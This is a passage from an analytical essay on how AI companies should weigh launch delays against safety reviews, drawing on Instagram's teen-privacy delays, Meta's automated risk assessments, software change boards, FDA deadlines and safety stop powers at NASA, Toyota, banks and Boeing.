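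Exempting proposals that look harmless is riskier. If three of the 9.5 weekly proposals skip review, the average time for the others falls from two weeks to about a day and a half. But the company then exempts about 156 proposals a year. If 1% of them are unsafe, one or two unsafe changes reach users each year without review.

Whoever sorts the proposals must do it before anyone has tested them, often from a short description by the team that wants to launch. The dispute over whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review shows how much depends on this step. A company can check its sorting by reviewing a random tenth of the exempted proposals. In this example that adds only 0.3 reviews a week, and over time the company would learn whether the changes that look harmless are harmless.

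### When a delay is worth its cost

A longer review costs money and may find nothing. Delaying a launch pays, on average, if

(chance of a serious defect) × (chance that the review finds and fixes it) × (loss the defect would cause) > (loss from each week of delay) × (number of weeks).

Suppose a new assistant has a 5% chance of a serious defect that would cause $1 billion of harm. A four-week review has a 50% chance of finding and fixing the defect if it exists, and each week of delay costs $5 million. The expected benefit of the review is 0.05 × 0.5 × $1 billion = $25 million, and the delay costs 4 × $5 million = $20 million. The review is worth $5 million more than it costs, even though 95% of such products have no such defect.

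Now suppose the company would bear only a fifth of the loss and other people would bear the rest. Its own expected benefit from the review is 0.05 × 0.5 × $200 million = $5 million. It still pays the full $20 million for the delay, so it ships. With these numbers, the company would wait only if it bore at least 80% of the loss.

A company may bear a small share of the losses for several reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many of AI's harms fall on third parties, and that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are delayed or hard to trace. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, add that when the law caps a developer's liability, the developer ignores any damage above the cap. A cap of $200 million would produce the one-fifth share in the example. Economic models such as *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026)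 also find that firms deploy more AI than is best for society when outsiders bear part of the losses.

Competition can further weaken the case for waiting. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two developers in which a catastrophe would harm both equally, whichever one caused it. The loss therefore cancels out when a developer compares launching first with waiting, so it gives neither developer a reason to wait, however large it is.

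The company and the public can also lose different amounts from a delay. If customers buy a similar product from a rival in the meantime, the company loses sales but the public loses little. If no rival has one, the public may lose more than the company does, which is one of the better arguments for speed. For example, a medical assistant that saves patients hours of worry is worth more to them than the subscription price, so an executive who counted only lost subscriptions would underestimate the harm of waiting.

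For waiting to help, people also have to learn something in the meantime. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that society should adopt a risky new technology gradually if people learn about its dangers over time and may be unable to reverse the choice later. They assume that people learn at the same rate however widely the technology is used. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Gans's contrary argument that faster adoption can be better if people learn about the harms by using the technology and can withdraw it if necessary.

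Some chatbot faults emerge only in use. If four weeks of laboratory review had only a 10% chance of finding the defect, the benefit would fall to $5 million and the delay would cost more than it saved. Guerreiro and colleagues favour testing with a small group before a wide release. If the harm is proportional to the number of users, testing the assistant with 1% of them limits the expected harm during the test to $0.5 million. That reasoning fails if one user could cause the entire loss, for example by using the model to design a weapon.

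### Why it matters who decides

Reviews usually find the easiest faults first. Suppose the four-week review has a 16% chance each week of finding the defect if it is there and nobody has found it yet, or about 50% over the four weeks. The first week is then worth $8 million in avoided harm, the second $6.7 million, the third $5.6 million and the fourth $4.7 million. Since each week costs $5 million, the best delay is three weeks, though four weeks is still better than no delay.

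A company that bears a fifth of the loss values the first week at only $1.6 million, so it launches at once, which is the right decision from its own point of view.

A head of safety might make the opposite mistake. Suppose she counts the whole loss from an accident because she expects to be blamed for it, but counts only $1 million of the weekly cost of delay because she has no sales target. She would continue the review for 12 weeks. The review would avoid $44 million of expected harm but cost $60 million, leaving everyone together $16 million worse off than if the company had launched on the first day.

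All three could agree on every test result and probability, and still one would launch today and another in three months, while the best choice for everyone is to launch in three weeks. More evidence wouldn't settle this, because they disagree about whose losses to count. The company has to either give the decision to someone who weighs both kinds of loss or change what its deciders stand to lose.

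*Strategic Preemption* takes the second route, proposing that a developer deposit money before deployment and forfeit it if it deploys without independent safety certification, even if no harm follows. In the four-week example, waiting gains the company $5 million and loses it $20 million, so it would wait if deploying without certification meant forfeiting more than $15 million.

### Delaying a safeguard

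Delaying a launch postpones any harm, but delaying a safeguard for a live product prolongs it, so the harm moves to the cost side of the calculation. Delaying a safeguard pays only if

(chance that the fix is faulty) × (chance that the review finds the fault) × (loss the fault would cause) > (harm the fix would prevent each week) × (number of weeks).

Suppose a live assistant leaks private details and causes $2 million of harm a week, and a filter would prevent three-quarters of it, or $1.5 million a week. Waiting four weeks for approval then costs $6 million. The filter has a 10% chance of a fault that would cost $4 million by blocking legitimate requests, and the review would find half of such faults. The expected benefit of the review is 0.1 × 0.5 × $4 million = $0.2 million, so the four-week review costs 30 times its expected benefit. A check that found as many faults in less than a day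 could be worth its cost.

A company that bears only part of the harm will also be too slow to add safeguards, for the same reason that it launches too early. If the filter prevents $1.5 million of harm a week and the company bears a fifth of that harm, the filter saves the company $0.3 million a week. If the filter also annoys customers, and the company loses $0.5 million a week because they use the assistant less, the company does better without the filter, even though it prevents three times as much harm as it costs.

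This argument is strongest for small, reversible fixes. A fix that involves retraining the model can introduce new faults, so it needs a review more like that of a launch. Postponing safety research, by contrast, can sometimes help. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers when a developer should pause work on more capable models to concentrate on safety research. Stronger models may make the research more productive later, and early findings may lose their value as models change, but waiting leaves the developer less protected against the hazards it already faces. In the paper's model, postponing the research is better only if the first two effects are both present and together outweigh the lost protection.

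If safety fixes get a faster approval route, product teams have a reason to call new features fixes. A company can limit this by deciding which changes qualify based on what they do. For example, it could accept only changes that restrict what the product does and that an engineer can undo within an hour.

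## Measured effects of delays and deadlines

The worked examples used invented numbers because AI companies seldom publish real ones. No published study appears to compare how long approval of AI products took with how much harm the products later caused. The closest evidence comes from social media, business software and medicines, and some of it consists only of predictions by people inside a company rather than measured outcomes.

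### Private accounts for teenagers on Instagram

Meta took about five years to make all teenagers' Instagram accounts private by default. A private account shows its posts only to followers the owner has accepted. Users could already choose this setting, but few people change default settings.

Lawyers for six US school districts suing Meta described the delay in a court filing, *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025). They quoted internal documents and sworn testimony, but chose the quotations to win a case. The internal events and figures below are their allegations unless another source is named.

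In autumn 2019, a Meta researcher interviewed Instagram users in Los Angeles. Almost all of them thought younger users should start with private accounts. The researcher recommended this for all teenagers, along with limits on tags, mentions and group messages from strangers. Meta then asked its growth team, whose job is to increase the number of users, what effect the change would have. One person replied that it would "likely smash engagement".

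By spring 2020, Meta had estimated that a new default would lose it 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year and prevent 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in Instagram's direct messages. In April, leaders told the researchers that Meta would not introduce the new default.

The company considered the change again in August 2020. The policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams all recommended launching it immediately. Only the growth team advised against it, predicting a 2.2% loss of daily teenage users over five years. Leaders did not launch the change that year, and employees later wrote that the effect on growth had been too large.

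The growth team doesn't seem to have had a veto, but its forecast outweighed the advice of five other teams. The lawyers attribute the decision to Meta's "leadership" without naming the person who made it. US senators later wrote to ask chief executive Mark Zuckerberg which teams had been involved (Senator Schatz's office, *Senators ask Meta why it waited so long*).

Meta made part of the change in 2021. It limited adults' ability to message teenagers who didn't follow them, and it preselected the private option on the sign-up screen for new users under 16. Teenagers who already had accounts kept their settings. In September 2024, Meta introduced Teen Accounts, with stricter settings for everyone under 18, and by the end of that year it had moved existing teenage users into private accounts.

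If both forecasts were right, each year of delay allowed about two billion unwanted interactions and let Meta keep 1.5 million teenage users, or roughly 1,300 interactions for each user kept. Teenagers bore the harm of the delay, while Meta benefited from it. The delay inequality predicts that a company in this situation will add a safeguard too late.

However, both numbers are predictions. The lawyers multiply the daily figure by 365 and treat the result as harm caused by the delay, which assumes the change would have worked fully from the first day. An unwanted interaction could also be anything from spam to a sexual approach. One employee wrote that the 2021 version had "no detectable benefit on integrity metrics", which are Meta's measures of abuse on its platforms.

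Gaps in that version may explain the poor result. In February 2022, staff found that half of the message requests to teenagers still came from adults, partly because the block didn't cover senders whose age Meta couldn't predict. The forecast may also have been too optimistic. Comparing abuse before and after the 2024 change would help settle this, but the lawyers' access to internal documents ended too early for them to do so.

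### Safeguards that few people switched on

In early 2020, Meta ran an experiment on another safeguard, hiding the number of likes on posts. Its researchers thought this would make users feel less pressure to compare themselves with others. Users in the test compared likes less often, but advertising revenue fell by 1% and time spent by 0.29%. Meta put the idea aside, then released it as an optional setting in 2021.

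Meta's test is better evidence than the forecasts about private accounts because it measured both the benefit and the drawback. But comparing likes less often is only a step towards better mental health, and the lawyers don't cite a measured effect on depression or eating disorders.

Several other safeguards also reached users as optional settings:

| Safeguard (dates and figures from the school districts' brief) | First proposed or announced | What Meta released | Share of users who turned it on |
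|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden like counts | 2019 | Optional setting, 2021 | 0.72% |
| Take a Break, a reminder to stop after 20 minutes | 2021 | Optional setting | 0.45% |
| Quiet Mode, which limits notifications | 2017 | Optional setting, 2023 | 0.26% |

A company can therefore approve a safeguard and still remove most of its effect. The time to launch does not measure this loss. Take a Break, for example, launched quickly, but almost nobody used it. Meta had forecast that more than 99% of teenagers would not.

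The team behind Meta's Take a Break reminder wanted to test a version that was on by default. An engineer could have switched the reminder off in minutes, but leaders refused the test because they regarded such a feature as a "one-way door", since removing it after launch would make Meta look bad.

### Meta's reply and the state of the cases

Meta denies that it ignored the problem. Its *Beyond the Headlines* (2026) lists suicide prevention tools (2017), private default settings for new users under 16 (2021), prompts to take breaks from its apps (2023), and Teen Accounts. A filter for nude images arrived six years after Meta identified the problem. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, argued in court that Meta had added other protections in those years, including limits on messages from adults, according to Malwarebytes' *Instagram flagged explicit messages to minors in 2018*.

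The existence of these tools doesn't show how many teenagers they protected. Mosseri also acknowledged in testimony that Meta had promoted a teen safety tool without disclosing how few people used it, as AFP reported in SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool*.

The lawsuits have not settled whether the claims about private accounts are accurate. In February 2026 a federal judge in California let one of the six districts, Breathitt County in Kentucky, continue its case (*Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The judge found enough dispute to justify a trial but did not decide whether the plaintiffs are right.

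The same judge also found many disputed facts in a case brought by 29 states, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). But she had already limited the states' claims about harmful design to filters that alter a person's appearance, features for restricting time on the platforms, and Instagram's option to hold several accounts. So even a verdict might not have decided whether Meta should have made accounts private sooner.

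The trial opened in August 2026 and ended without a verdict. On 26 August, the states announced that Meta would pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Meta also agreed to cap children's daily use, stop push notifications during school hours and limit features such as like counts. Years earlier, Meta's own staff had proposed versions of the last two measures. The settlement doesn't prove the allegations, since companies also settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial.

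In autumn 2026, a court began choosing a jury for a further trial of Meta and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, according to CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial*.

### Replacing most reviewers with software

Meta also tried to make review much faster. Until 2025, people carried out nearly all of its privacy and integrity reviews, in which staff debated how a product change might harm someone or be misused. Ha (2025) explained in *Meta plans to automate many of its product risk assessments* that a 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, requires the privacy reviews.

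NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025) reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. The company told staff about the change in March 2025 and began introducing it in April and May, according to heise's *Internal documents*.

Under Meta's new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its work and then gets an "instant decision" that lists the risks the AI has identified and the requirements the team must meet before launch (TipRanks, *Meta plans to automate many of product risk assessments, NPR reports*). Meta said it wanted to streamline decisions. According to the heise article, Meta also thought it needed more automation to compete with TikTok and OpenAI.

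Meta reportedly planned to use AI for most of its product risk assessments, and current and former employees warned that it might miss serious risks that people would have noticed, according to Engadget's *Meta will reportedly soon use AI for most product risk assessments*. They had particular reason to worry because documents about the plan discussed automating reviews of risks to young people and of violent or false content. A former executive also objected that the plan would create higher risks, according to TechRepublic's *Meta's Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, 'Creating Higher Risks' Says Former Exec* (2025).

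Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep human experts for new and complex questions. The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection* reports that products in the European Union would keep a separate process. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, called NPR's account a mischaracterisation. "AI is not making risk decisions," he said in an interview described in IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*.

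Both accounts could be accurate if people write the rules and the software only applies them. But the software would then depend on the product team's answers. For example, a team might add a feature for finding people who attend the same concert, and say it doesn't let adults contact children because the team has thought only about adult fans. A human reviewer with teenage children might point out that teenagers go to concerts too.

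The plan could also improve the difficult reviews. If reviewers who handled 100 changes a week handled only ten, they could spend ten times as long on each. That benefit would disappear if Meta cut the number of reviewers by the same proportion.

Meta does not appear to have published any results, such as the days saved or the share of serious risks that the software missed. The plan therefore shows how a large company chose to shorten its queue, but not how this affected users. Meta could find out by having people and software assess the same changes separately, then checking which had predicted the problems that later appeared.

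### Approval boards for business software

Ordinary software is easier to study because companies change it often. DORA's *Accelerate* (2019), a survey by a research group at Google Cloud, drew almost 1,000 responses, mostly from engineers and managers. Respondents reported how often their organisations released changes, how long finished code took to reach users, how long they took to recover from a failure, and what share of changes caused a failure that needed repair.

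DORA then sorted the respondents into four groups by performance. The best group released changes several times a day and reported failure rates of 15% or less. The weakest released changes between once a month and once every six months, and reported that about half of them failed.

Some organisations required a senior manager or an outside body, often called a change advisory board, to approve significant changes. Respondents from these organisations were 2.6 times more likely to belong to the weakest group. DORA also tested whether formal approval was associated with a lower failure rate, the usual reason for requiring it, and found no evidence that it was.

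The researchers suggested that requiring a board to approve every release could make failures more common, because teams save up their changes and release many together. A bundle of 50 changes is harder to check than a bundle of five, and when it fails, engineers have more places to look for the cause. The survey data fitted this explanation.

These findings don't establish that boards are useless or harmful. The 2.6 figure partly results from how DORA defined its groups, because slow delivery helps put an organisation in the weakest group and any approval that takes weeks slows delivery. The finding about failure rates avoids this problem, but it may exist because companies with troubled systems are the ones that create boards. DORA notes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals.

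Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of changes fail at companies with fragile systems, and that creating a board cuts this to 10%. Companies with sturdier systems already have a 10% failure rate, so they don't create a board. A survey would find the same failure rate at companies with and without boards, and therefore no benefit from boards, even though each board had halved its company's failures. A survey could also find this if boards had no effect and the two groups of companies were equally fragile.

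DORA's survey also relied on people's own estimates at one point in time. It recruited them through contacts, sponsors and social media, so the sample probably leaned towards organisations that already used the methods DORA recommends. Earlier surveys gave a similar result, with no correlation between external approval and failure rates, according to a 2018 book by members of the same team quoted in Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*. Repeated surveys make a chance result less likely, but they don't show whether the boards or the troubled systems came first.

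The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, examined a sample of firms' own records of more than a million software changes made in 2019 and published the results in *Implementing Technology Change* (2021). According to Pinsent Masons, 1.6% of all changes caused an incident, compared with 3.8% of major changes.

The firms' advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes, and some boards had rejected none (HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021)). The FCA suggested that boards might work more like flight control than like inspectors, deciding when each change could safely go ahead. But a high approval rate doesn't prove that a board has little influence, as with Aghion and Tirole's point about counting overruled proposals.

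The FCA also found that firms with older governance arrangements had more successful changes, as Regulation Tomorrow reported, which gives some support to formal oversight. The older arrangements might have improved through practice, or well-run firms might have set them up earlier.

Emergency changes failed 1.5% of the time, slightly less often than other changes. The FCA thought that staff might be more alert to the risks when making these changes. The lower failure rate gives some support to a quick approval route for urgent safety fixes, though emergency changes may also be smaller and simpler than the rest.

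DORA still relies on its 2019 results in its guidance, *Streamlining change approval*. It recommends that a colleague on the same team approve most changes, with automated tests to catch errors. It also recommends extra scrutiny for high-risk changes, and would leave decisions that trade speed against business risk to more senior people. It mainly objects to sending every change through the same slow process.

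### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before companies can sell it. Patients and manufacturers complained about long waits in the early 1990s, and Congress allowed the agency in 1992 to charge companies fees in return for faster reviews. Since a revision in 1997, the FDA has aimed to decide most applications within ten months, or six for priority drugs. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

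Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study of these deadlines' effect in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2008. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), they used approval times for all drugs with new active ingredients that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004. This let them compare the pattern of approvals before and after the deadlines existed.

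Once there were deadlines, approvals bunched up in the weeks before them. Compared with drugs approved at other times, drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a severe new warning on the label. For example, if 1% of the other drugs were withdrawn, about 5% of those approved just before a deadline would be.

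Companies rarely withdraw drugs, so the study had few cases, and its 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8. The result makes a link between deadlines and withdrawals plausible, but the true effect could be much smaller or larger than the estimate.

Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette (2008) that approving many drugs just before the deadline "might lead to unintended consequences". Reviewers who are short of time may leave a worrying result unexplained or accept a vague warning label. But difficult drugs may also reach the deadline more often because they take longer to review, and may cause more problems whatever the reviewers do.

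Drugs approved at the deadline did worse than drugs approved after it. This suggests that the deadline itself did some harm, because if difficulty were the whole explanation, the later drugs should have done at least as badly, since they took even longer. However, the FDA may have used the extra time to solve the problems that made those drugs late.

FDA staff disputed the data in a letter to the same journal later in 2008. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and other colleagues again found that approvals bunched before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems. They also found signs that deadlines interfered with discussion late in the review.

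A separate group led by Nicholas Downing followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010, and published the results in JAMA in 2017. About a third of the drugs later had a safety problem, meaning a withdrawal, a severe new warning or an official safety alert. Drugs approved close to the deadline had such problems at 1.9 times the rate of others, but drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer problems than the rest. This suggests that a short review can be safe when the evidence is clear, and that the risk comes from having to finish before the reviewers are ready.

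Faster approval also helped patients, because useful drugs reached them sooner. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most about 56,000 had been lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. By these estimates, the deadlines did more good than harm, even if they caused some dangerous approvals.

The estimate doesn't show that deadlines were the best way to gain those years, because the fees also paid for more reviewers, who could have shortened the wait without a fixed date. Psychiatric Times quotes an argument by Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn that relying "more on staffing and less on deadlines" would be as efficient without the added risk.

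### How far the findings apply to AI releases

The Instagram allegations apply best to everyday safeguards in AI products, such as reminders to take a break from a chatbot. These can also reduce how much people use the product, and they also protect few people if users have to find them in a menu. The allegations apply less well to safeguards against rare catastrophes, such as a filter that blocks instructions for making a weapon. The filter affects few customers, so a growth team has less reason to oppose it, but a short test can't measure how many attacks it prevents.

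Meta's automated reviews are most relevant to AI companies that use their own models to check new ones. Because a model tends to repeat its own mistakes, a single system could miss the same kind of risk in thousands of changes.

DORA's findings apply best to changes that engineers can detect and undo quickly, such as a new instruction to a chatbot, and much less to irreversible releases, such as a model that anyone can download. The survey also counted failures without measuring their severity, so a board that prevented one disaster and no minor faults would have looked useless.

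A completely new model is also hard to divide into small changes. A company can release it to a few users first, but those users get all its dangerous abilities at once. DORA's warning about bundling changes applies more easily to updates. If slow approval leads a company to combine three changes to a chatbot's behaviour in one release, testers may struggle to tell which one caused a problem.

The drug studies are the closest match for an AI launch with a fixed date, such as that of GPT-4o, whose testing was compressed. The danger may be greater for AI in two respects. A drug company finishes its main trials before the FDA's review period starts, so the deadline shortens only the time for examining the evidence, whereas an AI launch date can also shorten the time for collecting it. An AI company also usually approves its own product, while the FDA is independent of the companies whose drugs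 it reviews.

AI companies are better placed in another respect, because they can correct many faults within hours, while a drug's side effects may take years to emerge and are sometimes permanent. A fast correction doesn't undo damage done before anyone notices the fault.

It would be difficult to study directly whether longer reviews make AI launches safer, because serious harm is rare. Suppose 1% of launches cause serious harm after a long review and 2% do after a short one. By a standard formula, researchers would need about 2,300 launches of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The leading developers release far fewer major models than that. Researchers could instead study more common faults, such as updates that a company has to withdraw, but those faults may have different causes from the worst accidents.

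Companies also tend to review their most worrying models the longest, so a simple comparison could find more harm after long reviews and wrongly suggest that the reviews caused it. Researchers could partly address this problem by adapting the approach used in the drug studies. Developers often plan launches around annual events whose dates they set long before the models are ready, so researchers could compare models released just before such an event with similar models released at other times. They would need to know when testing began and ended, which AI companies seldom publish.

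## Ways to give safety staff the power to stop

After disasters that experts had seen coming but failed to prevent, several industries gave safety staff the power to stop work. Some of those powers later failed, often because managers bypassed them.

### NASA and the burden of proof

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that freezing weather would stiffen the rubber rings sealing the boosters' joints. NASA managers objected that the data didn't prove the seals would fail. Thiokol's executives then overruled their engineers and withdrew the advice. The company's senior representative at the launch site, Allan McDonald, refused to sign the approval, so a vice-president in Utah signed it. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

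Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, told the presidential commission on the Challenger accident that NASA had reversed the usual burden of proof. Thiokol normally had to show that a launch was safe, but the night before the accident its engineers had to show that it was unsafe. Every gap in the data then counted in favour of launching. The commission also found that the officials who made the final decision had never heard about the engineers' original advice against launching.

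NASA set up a safety office at its headquarters, but the shuttle programme still paid for much of the safety work on its own flights. In January 2003, a piece of foam struck Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit. Managers refused because nobody had shown that the pictures were necessary, which the engineers could not do without the pictures. Columbia broke up on its return, and another seven astronauts died.

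The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) expected to find a vigorous safety organisation at NASA, but found overconfident managers who followed "layered and cumbersome regulations" and neglected the fundamentals of safety. Board member Stephen Turcotte said the shuttle programme "should not be deciding its own margins", Warwick reported for FlightGlobal.

The board recommended an independent technical authority, and Spaceflight Now published the list of its proposed powers. The authority would set technical standards and be the only body that could waive them. It would decide which events counted as anomalies and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The power over anomalies mattered because managers had come to regard foam strikes as a maintenance problem, and events considered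 normal don't require a waiver.

NASA gave its chief engineer's office authority over technical requirements. An independent task group judged that this met the board's intent because it took those requirements out of the shuttle managers' direct control, according to a report that SpaceRef published.

The new arrangement was tested in 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against a July launch because foam could still break off the tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, arguing that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could shelter in the International Space Station until they were rescued. The two officials recorded their objection and didn't appeal, and the shuttle returned safely. They couldn't veto the launch, but everyone involved knew that they had advised against it and that Griffin had overruled them.

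The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without losing a crew, but this is weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, and at that rate it would have had about a two-in-three chance of completing 22 flights safely.

### Stops that anyone can use

On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who notices a fault pulls a cord or presses a button. A light comes on and a team leader hurries over. The line stops only if they haven't solved the problem by the time the car reaches the end of that work station. The company took the idea from its founder's looms, which stopped by themselves when a thread broke.

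The worker doesn't have to prove anything, because a false alarm wastes only a few minutes. OpenAI has a similar rule that staff should pause a training activity unless they can clear a serious alarm within 30 minutes.

General Motors, which ran a Californian factory with Toyota from 1984, gave workers in some of its other plants a cord to stop the line. The journalist Frank Langfitt reported in 2010 that managers in some of these plants shouted at workers who pulled it. The workers were formally allowed to stop the line, but the shouting taught them not to.

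The cord also works only for problems a worker can see. Toyota recalled millions of cars in 2009 and 2010 over unintended acceleration, but nobody on an assembly line could have spotted a floor mat that might trap the accelerator months later. In 2014, Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion to end a US criminal investigation into whether it had misled the public about the acceleration problem.

Oil and construction companies often give every worker "stop-work authority", the right to halt a task that looks dangerous. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had this authority in April 2010, when an explosion killed 11 of them. The crew had misread a pressure test and believed the well was sealed, so they saw no reason to stop.

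US rules for offshore drilling require companies to let all staff stop work that poses an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. Only a designated person can restart the work, and someone must record that decision in writing. An AI company could divide authority the same way. A junior engineer who sees an agent copying passwords shouldn't need a manager's permission to suspend it, while the decision to resume could wait for someone who understands the whole system. Hundreds of people can safely hold this power because each stop is short, but letting each of them cancel a release would be much riskier.

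### Risk officers and model reviewers in banks

Before the 2008 financial crisis, the trading side of many banks could ignore the risk officers. The court-appointed examiner who investigated the collapse of Lehman Brothers found that the bank had exceeded its own risk limits and then raised them.

US rules now require large bank holding companies to have a chief risk officer who reports both to the chief executive and to a risk committee of the board, so the committee also receives warnings that the chief executive dislikes. The company must also keep the officer's pay consistent with an objective assessment of risk.

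Banks also review the mathematical models they use to set prices or estimate losses. In 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and another regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), called for "effective challenge" by people with the independence, expertise and influence to get a model changed. Reviewers were to have the authority to restrict a model's use. They could let a bank use a model temporarily before they finished the review, but only with limits on its use and a deadline for completing the review.

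Guidance of this kind is not legally binding, and regulators have since eased their expectations. In October 2025 the OCC told community banks that it did not require them to validate their models every year.

Even reviewers with real power can give in to pressure. In January 2012, a JPMorgan trading office was breaching its risk limit and wanted to adopt a new model that roughly halved its estimated risk. The bank's reviewers approved the model, and the office later lost about $6 billion on its trades. JPMorgan's own 2013 report found some evidence that pressure had rushed the reviewers and made them more willing to overlook flaws, such as staff copying figures by hand between spreadsheets.

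Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for much of 2022 and failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's review found that when the bank's models showed too much exposure to rising interest rates, managers changed the models' assumptions. An AI company could similarly rewrite a dangerous-capability test after an AI model crosses the threshold. There may be a good scientific reason to rewrite the test, but the team that wants the launch shouldn't judge that.

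### Company engineers who acted for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few specialists to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets some of a manufacturer's engineers approve parts of a design on its behalf. These engineers know the aircraft well, but the manufacturer pays and promotes them.

Boeing used this system for the 737 MAX. One of the aircraft crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total, after flight-control software responded to false readings from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. In its 2020 report on the crashes, the House transportation committee described a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the delegated engineers who responded perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

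The committee also found that at least four of the delegated engineers knew a test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator, a delay Boeing considered potentially catastrophic. It found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA, although the rules did not clearly require the engineers to do so.

Congress changed the system in late 2020. The FAA must now approve the people manufacturers choose for this work, and managers who interfere with them can face fines. Boeing also reorganised its unit. But an expert panel reported in February 2024 that the company could still retaliate against these engineers through their pay or layoff ranking.

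Outsiders could do all product reviews, but they may not know enough about the products. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, estimated that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all certification work itself. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing safety certificates every other week for some newly built 737 MAX aircraft, partly so that government inspectors could spend more time watching production.

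AI regulators would face the same shortage of experts and may also be tempted to rely on company staff. A workable compromise would let those staff run the tests, but have someone outside the company select the staff, control their pay and be able to speak to them without a manager present.

### The parts of a stop power

These cases suggest that a stop power needs six parts. The rules in the last column are examples of how an AI company might provide them.

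| Part | What can happen without it | A possible rule at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Separate budget and reporting line | The people who want the launch set the reviewers' pay and pay for their tests | A board committee sets the safety team's budget, including computing power |
| Access to information | Reviewers learn of a product late or see only a summary | Reviewers can open test records and launch plans without asking |
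| A default of waiting | Silence or missing data lets the launch go ahead | The release system stays locked until a reviewer signs |
| Control of exemptions | The product team declares the review unnecessary | Only reviewers can grant an exemption, and it expires |
| Protection from dismissal | Reviewers have the power and are afraid to use it | The company needs the committee's consent to dismiss a reviewer |
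| Time limit on review | Reviewers can block a product by doing nothing | After a set period, a named person has to decide |

OpenAI's reporting line shows why the first part matters. Mia Glaese, who now runs both research and safety, reports to the chief research officer, Mark Chen, according to aidatumpoint's newsletter article *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*. In the memo announcing the change, Chen wrote that the company was training models faster and that release cycles had "come down greatly". OpenAI could keep this structure and adopt the banks' double reporting line by having its head of safety systems also report to the Safety and Security Committee.

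A time limit on reviews is hard to combine with a rule that launches wait for approval. If a launch goes ahead automatically after ten working days, a product team could deliver 300 pages of results on the ninth day and wait. But if the launch stays on hold until reviewers respond, they can block it without ever giving a reason. To avoid both problems, a company could start the ten days only when reviewers have the finished model and complete test data. If they hadn't decided by the end, the launch would stay on hold and a board committee would have three days to decide. The company could let small, reversible safety fixes go ahead automatically when the reviewers' time ran out.

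Protection from dismissal is also difficult to design. Thiokol gave McDonald and Boisjoly lesser roles after they testified about Challenger, and restored McDonald only after members of Congress objected. California's SB 53 bars large AI developers from punishing safety staff who report certain catastrophic dangers, but a reviewer who only refuses to approve a launch may not have reported anything the law covers.

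A company could require an independent person to hear a safety reviewer's side before a dismissal takes effect. It should still be able to dismiss reviewers, because some may be incompetent or leak secrets. Korbak and colleagues wrote that people at OpenAI were circulating an allegation about a board-level memo, and that nobody had ever raised the allegation with them. OpenAI maintains that it dismissed them for misconduct. A hearing might have led to the same result, but other staff would have had more reason to trust it.

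### Overrides with written reasons

Few companies would give a safety team an absolute veto, and doing so might be unwise because a stubborn reviewer could block a product that would save lives. A more realistic rule would allow overrides but make them visible. The executive who overrides a stop would sign a short statement of the reviewers' advice, the reasons for rejecting it and the remaining risk. The board's safety committee would receive this statement and the reviewers' original text before the launch, so that no manager could soften the reviewers' findings. Two people said this kind of softening happened with Google's Bard.

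Griffin's decision in 2006 came close to following this rule, but it also shows the rule's limits. A leader who is sure of his reasons will write them down and go ahead, so having to give a written reason mainly deters people who would find it hard to defend their decision.

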